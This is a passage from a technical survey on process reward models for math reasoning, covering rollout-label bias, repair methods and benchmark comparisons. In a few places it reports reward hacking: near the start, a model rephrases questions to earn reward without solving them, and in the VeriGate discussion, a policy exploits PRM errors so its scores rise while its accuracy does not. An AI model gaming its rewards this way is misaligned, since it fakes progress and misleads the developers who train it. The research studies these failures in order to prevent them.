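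A model trained with a strong prover's value as the reward, without subtracting the value before the step, learned to rephrase the question instead of solving it. The prover could still find the answer after each rephrasing, so the rephrasing earned a high reward. A reward for step correctness could have the same problem, because an accurate rephrasing contains no error. Rewarding progress, which is the change in the prover's value from before the step to after it, gives a rephrasing a reward close to zero.

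### Why progress is not correctness

A false step can count as progress, even though a correct restatement does not. In the example of the square with sides of 4 cm, suppose the prover reaches 16 in 95% of attempts from the first step. If the next step claims that the area is the sum of the sides, the prover might reach 16 every time, because the false rule and the correct one both give 16. The false step would earn +0.05, the increase in the prover's success rate.

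Progress reduces the part of outcome bias that comes from difficult problems. If the prover solves a problem only 5% of the time, a sound but routine step has a value of about 0.05 and could look like an error. Its progress is about zero, which is neutral. But a fatal error in the same problem can lower the value by at most 0.05, so progress may barely distinguish the error from the sound step.

This may explain why adding progress to rollout labels helps with error detection. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) trained PRMs on the same 80,000 solutions using either plain rollout labels or labels that combine value and progress. The combined labels raised the score on PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in individual steps, from 38.8 to 49.6. Based on the reported efficiency ratios, ProcessBench F1 was also about 30% higher. The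 combined labels required generating 2.4 times as many tokens.

*AutoPSV* (Lu et al., 2024) similarly reports that when a verifier is trained only on final answers, changes in its confidence from one step to the next can help identify errors. A sudden drop in the expected outcome is therefore useful evidence of a mistake, but it does not reveal errors that leave the outcome unchanged.

### Combining value with step correctness

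Some recent methods put value and correctness into a single score. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, train a PRM to predict this target, averaged over several rollouts:

target = r + γ^(number of steps remaining) × z

Here r is a reward for the step itself, z is 1 if the rollout reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and two steps remain. A sound step (r = 1) from which every rollout fails has a target of 1. A wrong step (r = 0) from which half the rollouts recover has a target of 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.41. A plain rollout label would rank the wrong step higher.

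This result depends on where r comes from. Shen and colleagues take r from annotations or an existing PRM, and they describe Math-Shepherd's rollout rule as a common way to get such labels. If r were also a hard rollout label, the sound step in the example would have r = 0 and the wrong step r = 1. The targets for these steps would then be 0 and 1.41, so the combined score would make the bias worse.

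Developers can also use the two signals separately. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does this in reinforcement learning with GRPO. If all the sampled solutions to a problem have wrong answers, their rewards are equal and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Before training, this happened on 45.6% of MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and on 41.7% with a 7-billion-parameter one. VeriGate uses a PRM's step scores only on these problems. When the samples include both right and wrong answers, the answer check alone determines the reward.

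Under this scheme, a step's reward is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. VeriGate then compares this reward with the average for the problem. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. When they instead trained on a single reward that combined the PRM's scores for the whole solution, the PRM scores rose but the share of right answers did not, because the model had learned to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

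VeriGate uses the PRM where the trained model's own value is least informative. If the model almost never solves a problem, its value is close to zero at every step, so the value cannot distinguish better attempts from worse ones. One attempt may still contain more sound steps than another before its first error. A PRM could reward this difference if it scored step correctness or predicted the success of a somewhat stronger completer.

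### Matching the score to the use

For Best-of-N and beam search, where only the final answer counts, a developer needs to estimate value, ideally with a model similar to the one that will finish the solution. In reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, the check should remain the main reward. Measuring progress under a suitable prover can then show which steps helped. A teacher marking a student's work or a mathematician checking a proof needs to know whether each step is correct, because a false argument is still wrong when its final answer is right.

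If developers treat a step's value (the chance of reaching the correct final answer from it) as a measure of its correctness, their PRM will give high scores to errors that leave the answer unchanged and low scores to sound work on hard problems. When they need value but use correctness instead, a search may explore true statements that don't help solve the problem, and a model in training may learn to pad its solutions with obvious steps. Best-of-N can miss the first kind of failure and ProcessBench can miss the second, so developers should test a PRM on the task they intend to use it for.

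## Repairs to the labels and the training objective

Developers who need a PRM to find errors can try to make its training labels reflect step correctness more closely, or they can change how the model learns from those labels. Such repairs also help test what causes outcome bias. If a method removes one kind of labelling error without changing the solutions or the base model, the change in the trained PRM indicates how much that error mattered.

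Positive rollout labels on wrong steps should lower the share of ProcessBench errors that a PRM locates, while negative labels on sound steps should lower the share of sound solutions that it accepts. Fixing only one of these problems can raise the average F1 a good deal, so it helps to look at the two accuracies separately, especially on hard sources such as OlympiadBench.

### Keeping solutions on which rollouts and a judge agree

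Consensus filtering, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, compares two estimates of where a solution first goes wrong. One comes from rollouts, and the other from a language model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, that checks each step. The filter keeps a solution in the training set only if both estimates give the same position or neither finds an error.

The team first applied the filter to its 860,000 solutions and kept about 40% of them. A PRM trained on this subset did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The judge alone could therefore account for the whole improvement in this experiment, and adding the rollouts only reduced the number of solutions needed.

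The effect was much larger on the team's set of 3 million solutions, of which the filter kept 1.5 million. Without filtering, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on hard labels had an average F1 of 40.2. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the filtered version that the team released, has an average F1 of 73.5 and uses the same base model. On OlympiadBench, it locates 55.7% of the errors, up from 13.2%, and accepts 85.5% of the sound solutions, up from 28.0%. The filter therefore seems to deal with both kinds of label error. It is unclear why it helped so much more on the larger set. That set included solutions from newer models, and the filter kept about four times as many solutions, but no experiment separates these factors.

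The PRM may simply have absorbed the judge's knowledge of mathematics. Testing this would have required training another PRM on the judge's labels for all 3 million solutions. But copying cannot be the whole explanation, because the judge itself scores only 61.2 as a prompted critic. The PRM can do better than the judge because the filter removes solutions on which the judge and the rollouts disagree. When the judge misses an error that the rollouts detect, its label would train the PRM to accept a wrong step, so it is better to lose the solution. It is also better to lose a sound solution that the judge accepts but the completer cannot finish.

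The filter cannot add a label for an error that the rollouts missed. All eight rollouts failed from every labelled error that remains, so few of these errors can leave the final answer right. Even so, the released PRM finds such errors nearly as well as others. The table repeats the earlier comparison of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions for this PRM.

| Source | Errors located, right answer | Errors located, wrong answer |
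|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.1% | 68.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 48.4% | 58.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 56.0% | 54.8% |

Only OlympiadBench still has a clear gap. A PRM apparently does not need many labelled examples of errors that leave the answer right. It may be enough to remove many of the solutions where such errors are labelled "correct". The filter does this whenever the judge detects the error.

### Why hard labels do better only after filtering

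In Zhang and colleagues' study, hard labels outperformed soft ones only after filtering, and a small example suggests why. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed after a sound step, and one of eight succeeds after a wrong step.

| | Sound step | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | 1 | 0 |
| Hard label | 1 | 1 |
| Soft label | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Before filtering, the hard label is badly wrong about the second step, which is incorrect, and the soft label is badly wrong about the first, which is sound. If the judge flags the second step, the filter discards that solution and the hard label's error with it. The first step stays in the data with a soft label of 0.25, even though the judge accepted it.

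Filtering brings hard labels close to step correctness, while soft labels still measure how difficult the rest of the problem is. Soft labels also improved after filtering, but by less. The choice of target therefore mattered more once much of the noise was gone, which supports the view that the labels have the wrong target as well as too much noise.

### Discounting rollouts that correct the step

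Consensus filtering needs a judge that can check the mathematics. Xie and colleagues give their judge the easier task of spotting successful rollouts that explicitly correct the step being labelled. They use this reflection check to measure label quality and to prepare training data.

Suppose that three of eight rollouts from the earlier solution that treats 481 as prime reach the right answer, and that all three later include the correction 481 = 13 × 37. The check discounts all three, and the label changes from "correct" to "wrong". If the judge misses just one of these corrections, the label stays "correct", because a hard label needs only one success. The check also misses rollouts that use the right factors without mentioning the earlier claim.

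The reflection check cannot help when a completer fails after a sound step, so Xie and colleagues add a second repair during training. They train a PRM on the corrected labels, use it to score every step in its own training data, and compare each score r with the current label y:

new label = r if |r − y| > δ, and y otherwise

The model is then trained again on the new labels, and the process repeats. If δ is 0.5, for example, a step with a label of 0 and a score of 0.8 gets a new label of 0.8, while a step with a label of 1 and a score of 0.7 keeps its label. The rule assumes that most labels are right after the reflection check, so a large disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than from a bad prediction.

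Xie and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on 128,000 solutions containing about a million steps. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer, with eight rollouts per step, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. Each pair of numbers shows the percentage of errors located, then the percentage of sound solutions accepted.

| Training labels | Average F1 | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
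|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts only | 30.4 | 12.6 / 60.1 | 12.9 / 54.6 |
| Self-corrected rollouts discounted | 44.3 | 22.5 / 61.2 | 20.8 / 55.7 |
| Iterative relabelling added | 57.4 | 35.8 / 60.5 | 32.9 / 61.9 |

The middle F1 score is probably too low. The accuracies that Xie and colleagues report for that PRM give an average of about 47, so the reflection check would account for more than half of the total gain.

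Discounting self-corrected rollouts greatly increased the share of errors that the PRM located and hardly changed its acceptance of sound solutions. We would expect this from a repair that removes only false positive labels, so the completer's corrections seem to be an important cause of missed errors. The judge's mathematical knowledge probably doesn't explain the gain, because the same 7B model averaged an F1 of only 36.8 when Ding and colleagues prompted it as a critic, and here it only had to recognise that one passage revised another.

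Xie and colleagues intended iterative relabelling mainly to correct negative labels on sound steps, but acceptance of sound OlympiadBench solutions stayed at about 60%, and most of the improvement again came from locating errors. This may be because relabelling changes a label only when the PRM's prediction differs from it. If a PRM has learned that steps in difficult problems usually have negative labels, it will predict negative labels for sound steps in those problems too, and the wrong labels will stay. Relabelling can therefore remove random errors while preserving the systematic ones that cause outcome bias.

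Both repairs also improved Best-of-8 selection, from 71.5% to 74.7% and then to 75.9%, although majority voting reached 75.8% on the same problems. The improvement is a little surprising, because a label that ignores self-corrected successes is a worse estimate of value. The cleaner labels may have helped the PRM detect bad reasoning in finished solutions, where no further correction is possible.

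### Correcting for the completer's ability

SCAN, which Ding and colleagues developed from their study of label noise, uses the completer's success rate on each problem instead of a judge. They estimate this rate from 64 or 128 attempts to solve the problem from the beginning. SCAN leaves out problems with low success rates because a failed rollout on such a problem is weak evidence that a step is wrong.

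For the remaining problems, SCAN treats every step of a right-answer solution as correct without running any rollouts. For a wrong-answer solution, it runs eight rollouts from each step in turn until it reaches a step from which none succeeds. It then labels the steps as follows:

- The step from which no rollout succeeds gets a label of 0.
- The two steps before it get the label min(c ÷ S, 1), where c is the fraction of rollouts that succeed from the step and S is the completer's success rate on the whole problem.
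- All earlier steps get a label of 1.

SCAN divides the soft label by S, the completer's success rate on the whole problem, which removes some of the effect of difficulty. Suppose the completer solves a problem 40% of the time and succeeds in three of eight rollouts after a sound step. An ordinary soft label would be 0.375, which makes the step look doubtful. SCAN's label is 0.375 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.94, because the step has hardly changed the completer's chances. SCAN's label resembles the progress measure of Setlur and colleagues, but it uses a ratio instead of a difference and always compares a step with the start of the problem.

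SCAN uses a two-step tolerance window because rollout labels often place an error slightly too late. Suppose the completer solves a problem 80% of the time. Given a flawed solution, it runs eight rollouts from each step, and six succeed from step 4, two from step 5 and none from step 6. Ordinary hard labels would put the error at step 6. SCAN divides each success rate by 0.8 and labels the three steps 0.94, 0.31 and 0, which allows for the error possibly being in step 5. Ding and colleagues found that a two-step window worked better than purely hard or purely soft labels.

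SCAN's 7B PRM reached an average F1 of 56.8 when trained on 101,000 solutions labelled by a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters. Adding 97,000 solutions labelled by two other models raised this to 59.1. The same base model trained on the human-labelled PRM800K scores 56.5. On OlympiadBench, however, the SCAN PRM trained on the larger dataset locates 44.2% of the errors and accepts only 47.8% of the sound solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels locates 35.7% and accepts 87.3%. SCAN's labels therefore did not prevent false alarms on hard problems. Leaving such problems out of the training data avoids many bad labels but also gives the PRM fewer examples of sound work on them.

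Ding and colleagues report an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1 over the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted as a critic without any PRM training. The 39-point gain therefore combines the effects of denoising and of training a PRM at all. A PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels is a fairer baseline, and in their ablation both the division and the tolerance window improve on it.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) later found a much smaller benefit. They applied SCAN's label correction to the Math-Shepherd solutions and trained the same base model, which reached an average F1 of 29.1, compared with 27.8 for the original rollout labels. They used an older completer and existing solutions, whereas Ding and colleagues generated new solutions and selected problems that suited the completer. Much of SCAN's advantage may therefore come from choosing better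 data to label rather than from its formula.

Ding and colleagues also combined SCAN with consensus filtering, using the reasoning model QwQ-32B as the judge. With 100,000 solutions in each case, ordinary rollout labels led to an F1 of 52.5 and SCAN's labels to 60.8. The quality of the rollout labels made a difference of eight points even with a strong judge, because the labels help decide which solutions the filter keeps. Both PRMs were worse than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, although QwQ-32B is a far better critic than the judge used for that model, perhaps because they had only a fifteenth of the training data.

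### Learning from final answers alone

Rollouts are one way to turn information about final answers into labels for individual steps. Jia and colleagues instead have the PRM learn during training which steps are responsible for a wrong answer. Comparing the two methods could help show whether outcome bias comes from using final answers at all or from how rollouts use them to label steps.

One method trains the PRM using only final-answer labels, with no labels for individual steps. It follows a weakest-link rule, under which a solution is correct only if every step is correct. After each step, the PRM predicts the probability that the solution so far contains an error. A pooling function combines these predictions into one probability for the whole solution, and training compares that probability with the final answer's label (1 for wrong, 0 for right).

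The most direct way to apply the rule is max pooling, which takes the highest prediction. When Jia and colleagues tried this on the Math-Shepherd data, performance on the MATH portion of ProcessBench first improved and then collapsed. They found that in 1,024 solutions with wrong answers, the PRM's error predictions were close to zero until the last step, where they rose sharply. The last prediction uses the complete solution, including its answer, so it is enough to determine the label, and the PRM had become an ORM even though no rollouts were involved.

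Softmax-weighted pooling prevents the last step from taking all the credit. It gives every prediction some weight and gives higher ones more:

pooled probability = Σ wₜ pₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ ÷ α) ÷ Σⱼ exp(pⱼ ÷ α)

The temperature α controls how evenly the weight is spread. Suppose a PRM gives three successive steps error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Pooling | Weights of the three steps | Pooled probability |
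|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Softmax, α = 1 | 0.23, 0.26, 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Softmax, α = 0.2 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Maximum | 0, 0, 1 | 0.90 |

If the final answer is wrong, training raises all three predictions in proportion to their weights, including those for the two sound steps. Predictions for sound steps stay low because similar steps also appear in solutions with correct answers, where training lowers their predictions. Jia and colleagues treat the weights as constants when they update the model. Otherwise, a step that received a high prediction by chance would get more weight and an even higher prediction.

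For a small enough α, a PRM that labels every step correctly provably has the lowest possible loss. The proof assumes that no set of sound steps appears too much more often in wrong solutions than in correct ones. This is less likely to hold for hard problems. If a model solves a problem only 5% of the time, a sound first step that all its solutions share appears in 19 solutions with wrong answers for every one with a right answer. As this ratio grows, so does the risk that a large α will teach the PRM to treat the step as an error. The proof also assumes that solution labels reflect whether the reasoning is sound, but labels based on final answers sometimes do not.

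In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues kept Math-Shepherd's solutions and final-answer labels and discarded its rollout labels. The table shows average F1 for PRMs trained on the same solutions.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's rollout labels | 27.8 | 21.8 |
| ImplicitPRM (final answers, credit spread evenly) | 32.5 | 30.9 |
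| Weakest-link training (final answers) | 40.2 | 37.6 |

The rollout labels contain much more information about outcomes because they come from eight attempts per step instead of one answer per solution. If outcome information were itself the problem, discarding the rollouts should not have helped this much. ImplicitPRM is another useful comparison because it uses the same final answers and differs mainly in how it assigns credit. A substantial part of the difference therefore seems to come from how a method assigns outcomes to steps.

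The size of the gain is less certain, because Jia and colleagues chose α = 1 for its result on the MATH portion of ProcessBench, whereas the PRM trained on rollout labels had no comparable setting to tune. With α = 1, the largest weight is at most about 2.7 times the smallest, so the pooling is closer to an average than the name "weakest link" suggests. The new PRM also still misses most errors on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, it locates 15.4% of the errors, compared with 6.8% for the PRM trained on rollout labels, and its acceptance of sound solutions falls from 93.8% to 86.1%.

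Jia and colleagues also tested how well the method assigns credit when the solution labels are accurate. They took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them with errors, and reduced each solution's human step labels to a single label for whether it contained any error. With Qwen3-4B as the base model and α = 0.2, the PRM learned to locate errors well without labels for their positions, reaching an average F1 of 64.3, close to that of a PRM trained on all the step labels.

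Final answers are less reliable than these labels because a flawed solution can end in the right answer. To imitate this, Jia and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones that were still labeled "correct". F1 fell only to 62.0. At most 20% of ProcessBench's right-answer solutions from GSM8K and MATH, the two sources that Math-Shepherd covers, contain errors. If similar rates apply to the training data, such solutions alone are unlikely to explain why the PRM trained on final answers scored 24 points lower. The base model and the solutions also differed, and the experiments do not show how much each contributed.

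### Labels that need no rollouts

In planning problems, a program can label steps exactly. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generated 14,714 problems with about a million labelled steps in 11 domains, such as stacking blocks and the Tower of Hanoi. A planning program that always finds a shortest solution determines the label of each action. An illegal action gets 0, a legal action that makes the goal unreachable gets 0.25, and one that forces the solver to backtrack gets 0.5. Other legal actions get 1 if they belong to a shortest solution and 0.75 if they do not. These labels have no sampling error and do not depend on a completer's ability, but they still measure more than correctness. In the puzzle game Sokoban, pushing a box into a corner can be legal but make the puzzle unsolvable, so it would get 0.25. Pisano and Navigli report that adding this data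 to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved PRMs on mathematical and especially non-mathematical reasoning. Because they added the new labels to existing ones, the improvement could come from more varied problems as well as more precise labels.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use final answers. For each possible position of the first error, the method inserts a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the step in question, then measures the probability that a language model assigns to these signs. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after three successive steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability that the first error is in step 3 is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, which is higher than for any other position or for no error. To get better estimates, Gadetsky and colleagues score several solutions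 together, so that the model can use the earlier ones as examples. They then train a PRM to favour the most probable positions. They used the solutions in PRM800K without their labels, and used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to score the solutions and as the starting point for the PRM. The PRM's accuracy in finding the first error was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of the original model scoring each solution separately, with the largest gains on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Because this training doesn't depend on whether a completer reaches the right answer, the PRM avoids that source of bias, but it can still learn the language model's mathematical errors.

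### Scores of the repaired models

The table lists average ProcessBench F1 for the repairs and for human labels. Models from different studies were trained on different solutions as well as different labels, so a higher score does not by itself mean a better repair.

| Method | Label source | Base model | F1 | Main limit on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels (Zhang and colleagues) | Annotators of PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 56.5 | Solutions to MATH problems only |
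| Consensus filtering (Zhang and colleagues) | Rollouts and a 72B judge in agreement | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 73.5 | Far more training data than any other row |
| Reflection check (Xie and colleagues) | Rollouts, with a 7B judge to detect corrections | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 44.3 | Reported accuracies imply about 47 |
| Reflection check and relabelling (Xie and colleagues) | As above, revised by the PRM | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 57.4 | Comparable with the row above |
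| SCAN, larger dataset (Ding and colleagues) | Rollouts from three small completers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59.1 | Training problems selected to suit the completers |
| Weakest-link training (Jia and colleagues) | Final answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | Temperature chosen on part of ProcessBench |
| Weakest-link training (Jia and colleagues) | One label per solution, from human step labels | Qwen3-4B | 64.3 | Different base model, and labels that required human annotation |

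## Why prompted reasoning models find first errors better

Several reasoning models, given only a prompt, find first errors better than the best consensus-filtered PRM from Zhang and colleagues, which has 72 billion parameters. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, has the highest score in the table below. Its result comes from Zheng and colleagues' original evaluation, and the results for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 come from Feng and colleagues.

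| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 90.2 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 89.3 | 86.5 | 82.1 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, filtered labels | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
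| 7B PRM, rollout labels (Qwen team's data) | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Math-Shepherd's original 7B PRM, rollout labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

QwQ-32B scores 3 to 7 points higher than the filtered PRM on every source. It outscores the PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels by 16 points on GSM8K and by 62 on OlympiadBench.

Prompting alone does not make a model good at this task. As critics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores 19.9 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 5.1, both below every PRM in the table. At least four factors could contribute to the reasoning models' advantage over PRMs trained on rollout labels. The reasoning models did not learn to judge steps from outcome-biased labels, they write out their reasoning before judging, most are larger and better at mathematics, and the test may suit prompted critics better than PRMs.

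### Newer models and harder solutions

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) is a more difficult test built from 80 recent Olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the solutions' 1,860 steps. A step counts as wrong if it relies on a result that the solution has not properly justified. Because 78.5% of the solutions are to open-ended problems, a critic usually cannot just compare a short final answer with its own.

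The table shows F1, calculated as in ProcessBench, for finding the first error and for deciding whether the whole solution is correct.

| Model | First error | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 69.7 | 89.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | 60.6 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 45.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 32.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 26.8 | 63.2 |
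| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 16.4 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted | 2.5 | 28.2 |

The best reasoning models are still well ahead of the best PRM. But Qwen3-32B, which can also reason at length, is worse at finding first errors than a PRM with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary prompted models do especially badly. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, but here its F1 was 2.5 and its average accuracy 49.4%, which implies an accuracy of about 98% on one kind of solution, correct or flawed, and 1% on the other. The 1% must be for flawed solutions, because Pandit and colleagues found that weaker models mark nearly every step as correct.

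This comparison is limited because GPT-5 judged some of its own solutions and none of the PRMs in the table were trained on unfiltered rollout labels. The most recent models in it are from 2025, and newer reasoning models may have overtaken them.

PRMs have improved too, particularly those that write an analysis before judging. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports ProcessBench scores of 74.3 for a 4B PRM and 75.8 for a 14B one. Fan and colleagues' best 4B model, which writes out its checks and was trained on final-answer labels, reached 85.2, slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. A small model with suitable training can therefore match a much larger one that is only prompted.

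### Comparing models with 7 billion parameters

Comparing only 7B models from the Qwen family removes most of the difference in size. Four of the five results below come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, either prompted or fine-tuned as a PRM. The fifth comes from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a related model trained to reason by imitating text generated by DeepSeek-R1.

| Model or training labels | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Average F1 |
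|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted | 26.8 | 14.2 | 19.9 |
| PRM, rollout labels (Qwen team's data) | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted | 60.8 | 47.9 | 53.0 |
| PRM, human labels | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 |
| PRM, consensus-filtered labels | 82.4 | 67.5 | 73.5 |

Training on rollout labels doubles the prompted model's score, so the model learns something about errors from them. But nearly all of the gain is on easier problems, and on OlympiadBench it is only five points.

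On GSM8K, the small reasoning model does worse than the PRM trained on rollout labels, but it does much better on OlympiadBench. We would expect this if outcome-biased labels made the PRM less accurate on hard problems.

Better labels remove the small reasoning model's advantage. On OlympiadBench, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the PRM trained on human labels locate almost the same share of errors (35.6% and 35.7%). But the PRM accepts 87.3% of the error-free solutions, while the reasoning model accepts 73.5%. The consensus-filtered PRM is better than the reasoning model at both tasks.

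These figures give a rough estimate of how much the labels matter. QwQ-32B leads the PRM trained on rollout labels by 43.6 points. Training on human labels instead closes 16.4 points of that gap (about 38%), and training on consensus-filtered labels closes 33.4 points (about 77%).

Factors besides outcome bias affect both percentages. The first may be too low because PRM800K is smaller and has a narrower range, and the second may be too high because of the judge's mathematical knowledge and the larger training set.

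### How much size explains

The consensus-filtered PRM gains only 4.8 points when scaled from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Size seems to matter more for models that reason at length. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scores 76.7, almost 24 points more than the 7B version.

Reasoning training also makes a large difference among models of the same size. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 49.3 as a critic, compared with 76.7 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 83.7 for QwQ-32B. At 7 billion parameters, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 33 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. All of these critics write an analysis before their verdict, so the advantage comes from the kind of reasoning a model has learned, not just from writing an analysis first.

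Zheng and colleagues print an example of such reasoning by QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of QwQ-32B. A solution claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The critic expresses doubt and tests the claim with θ = 30°. It finds that cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°, rejects the claim and correctly identifies the paragraph containing the error. A PRM that outputs a score immediately after each step cannot write out a test like this before scoring.

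### Differences in how models take the test

Zheng and colleagues sampled eight responses per case from each open-source critic and took a majority vote. QwQ-32B-Preview's average F1 was 71.5 with voting. When it gave a single response, always choosing the most likely next token, its four F1 scores average about 49, which is below the 56.5 of the 7B PRM trained on human labels.

QwQ-32B-Preview's single responses were worse than voting on both sound and flawed solutions. On GSM8K, for example, it accepted 67.4% of sound solutions with a single response, compared with 95.3% with voting. Many of the single responses may have ended without a usable verdict, since reasoning models can get stuck repeating themselves when they always choose the most likely token. Voting helped Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct much less, raising its average from 58.5 to 61.2.

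Voting cannot explain the whole gap, because o1-mini had only one attempt per case and still scored highest. Feng and colleagues do not report the number of attempts for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, so voting may account for some of those models' lead over PRMs.

Using a PRM's step scores to locate the first error also lets false alarms accumulate across steps. If a PRM wrongly rejected 3% of sound steps, independently of one another, it would reject about 24% (1 − 0.97⁹) of sound nine-step solutions. A critic gives one verdict on the whole solution, so it can recheck a doubtful step before answering.

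A better threshold could reduce these false alarms, but a gain of a few points, like the Skywork PRMs' gain, would barely narrow the 62-point gap on OlympiadBench. PRMs trained on human or filtered labels do much better with the same conversion.

*Hard2Verify* allows a further check because its whole-solution score does not depend on locating the error. Pandit and colleagues had critics label every step, as PRMs do, and counted a solution as flawed if they labelled any step incorrect. DeepSeek-R1 led Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B by 8 points both on this measure and on finding the first error. For these two models, at least, the critic's advantage does not come from being asked directly for the error's position.

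Access to later steps may matter more. Critics use the complete solution, whereas most PRMs score a step using only the text up to that point. A contradiction in step 7 may reveal a mistake in step 3 that looked harmless. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues gave their PRM access to later steps, the share of cases in which it misplaced the first error fell from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute much of this drop to exploratory detours that look wrong until later steps use them.

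### Adding written reasoning to human labels

To separate the effect of written reasoning from that of label quality, we need to compare models trained on the same labels with and without written reasoning. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this for human labels. Like the human-labelled PRM from Zhang and colleagues, its model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and used PRM800K, but it was trained to write an analysis of each step before judging it.

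PRM800K contains labels but no analyses of this kind, so She and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write four for each case. They kept only the analyses whose verdict matched the human label and fine-tuned the 7B model on about 289,000 of them. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce preferred responses, in this case analyses that agreed with the human label.

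| Training on PRM800K | Flawed OlympiadBench solutions located | Sound OlympiadBench solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 |
| Written analysis | 48.6% | 77.3% | 65.2 |
| Written analysis and DPO | 60.2% | 67.8% | 70.4 |

The model that writes its reasoning finds many more errors but also rejects more sound solutions. Some of the improvement may have come from the 70B model's knowledge of mathematics, although the final 7B model scores well above the 58.0 that the 70B model scores as a critic. The reasoning PRM also used more computation at test time, because She and colleagues averaged ten analyses per step.

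Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found instead that 14B PRMs did better when trained to give only verdicts, without explanations. To label the training data, Qwen3-32B judged each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. The PRM that gave only verdicts reached an average F1 of 67.5, while the one that also explained each verdict reached 65.7. The version without explanations also scored higher with every other labelling method they compared.

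Written reasoning therefore does not automatically help. Both of these PRMs saw the complete solution, which may have reduced the benefit of further analysis. The 14B model also learned only to imitate explanations written by another model. When Rahman and colleagues used the two PRMs as rewards in reinforcement learning, however, the models trained with the PRM with explanations answered 47.4% of problems correctly on average across six benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for those trained with the PRM without explanations.

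### Adding written reasoning to rollout labels

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept rollouts as the source of labels in *StepWiser* but trained a judge that reasons before it gives a verdict. They first taught the solution-writing model to divide its solutions into larger pieces, each with a single purpose, which gives the judge more context and reduces the number of pieces that need rollouts.

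They tried several ways to turn rollout results into labels. The simplest is the usual hard label. Another adapts the progress reward of Setlur and colleagues, described earlier, and labels a piece as good if this sum is above zero:

value after the piece + α × (change in the Best-of-n value)

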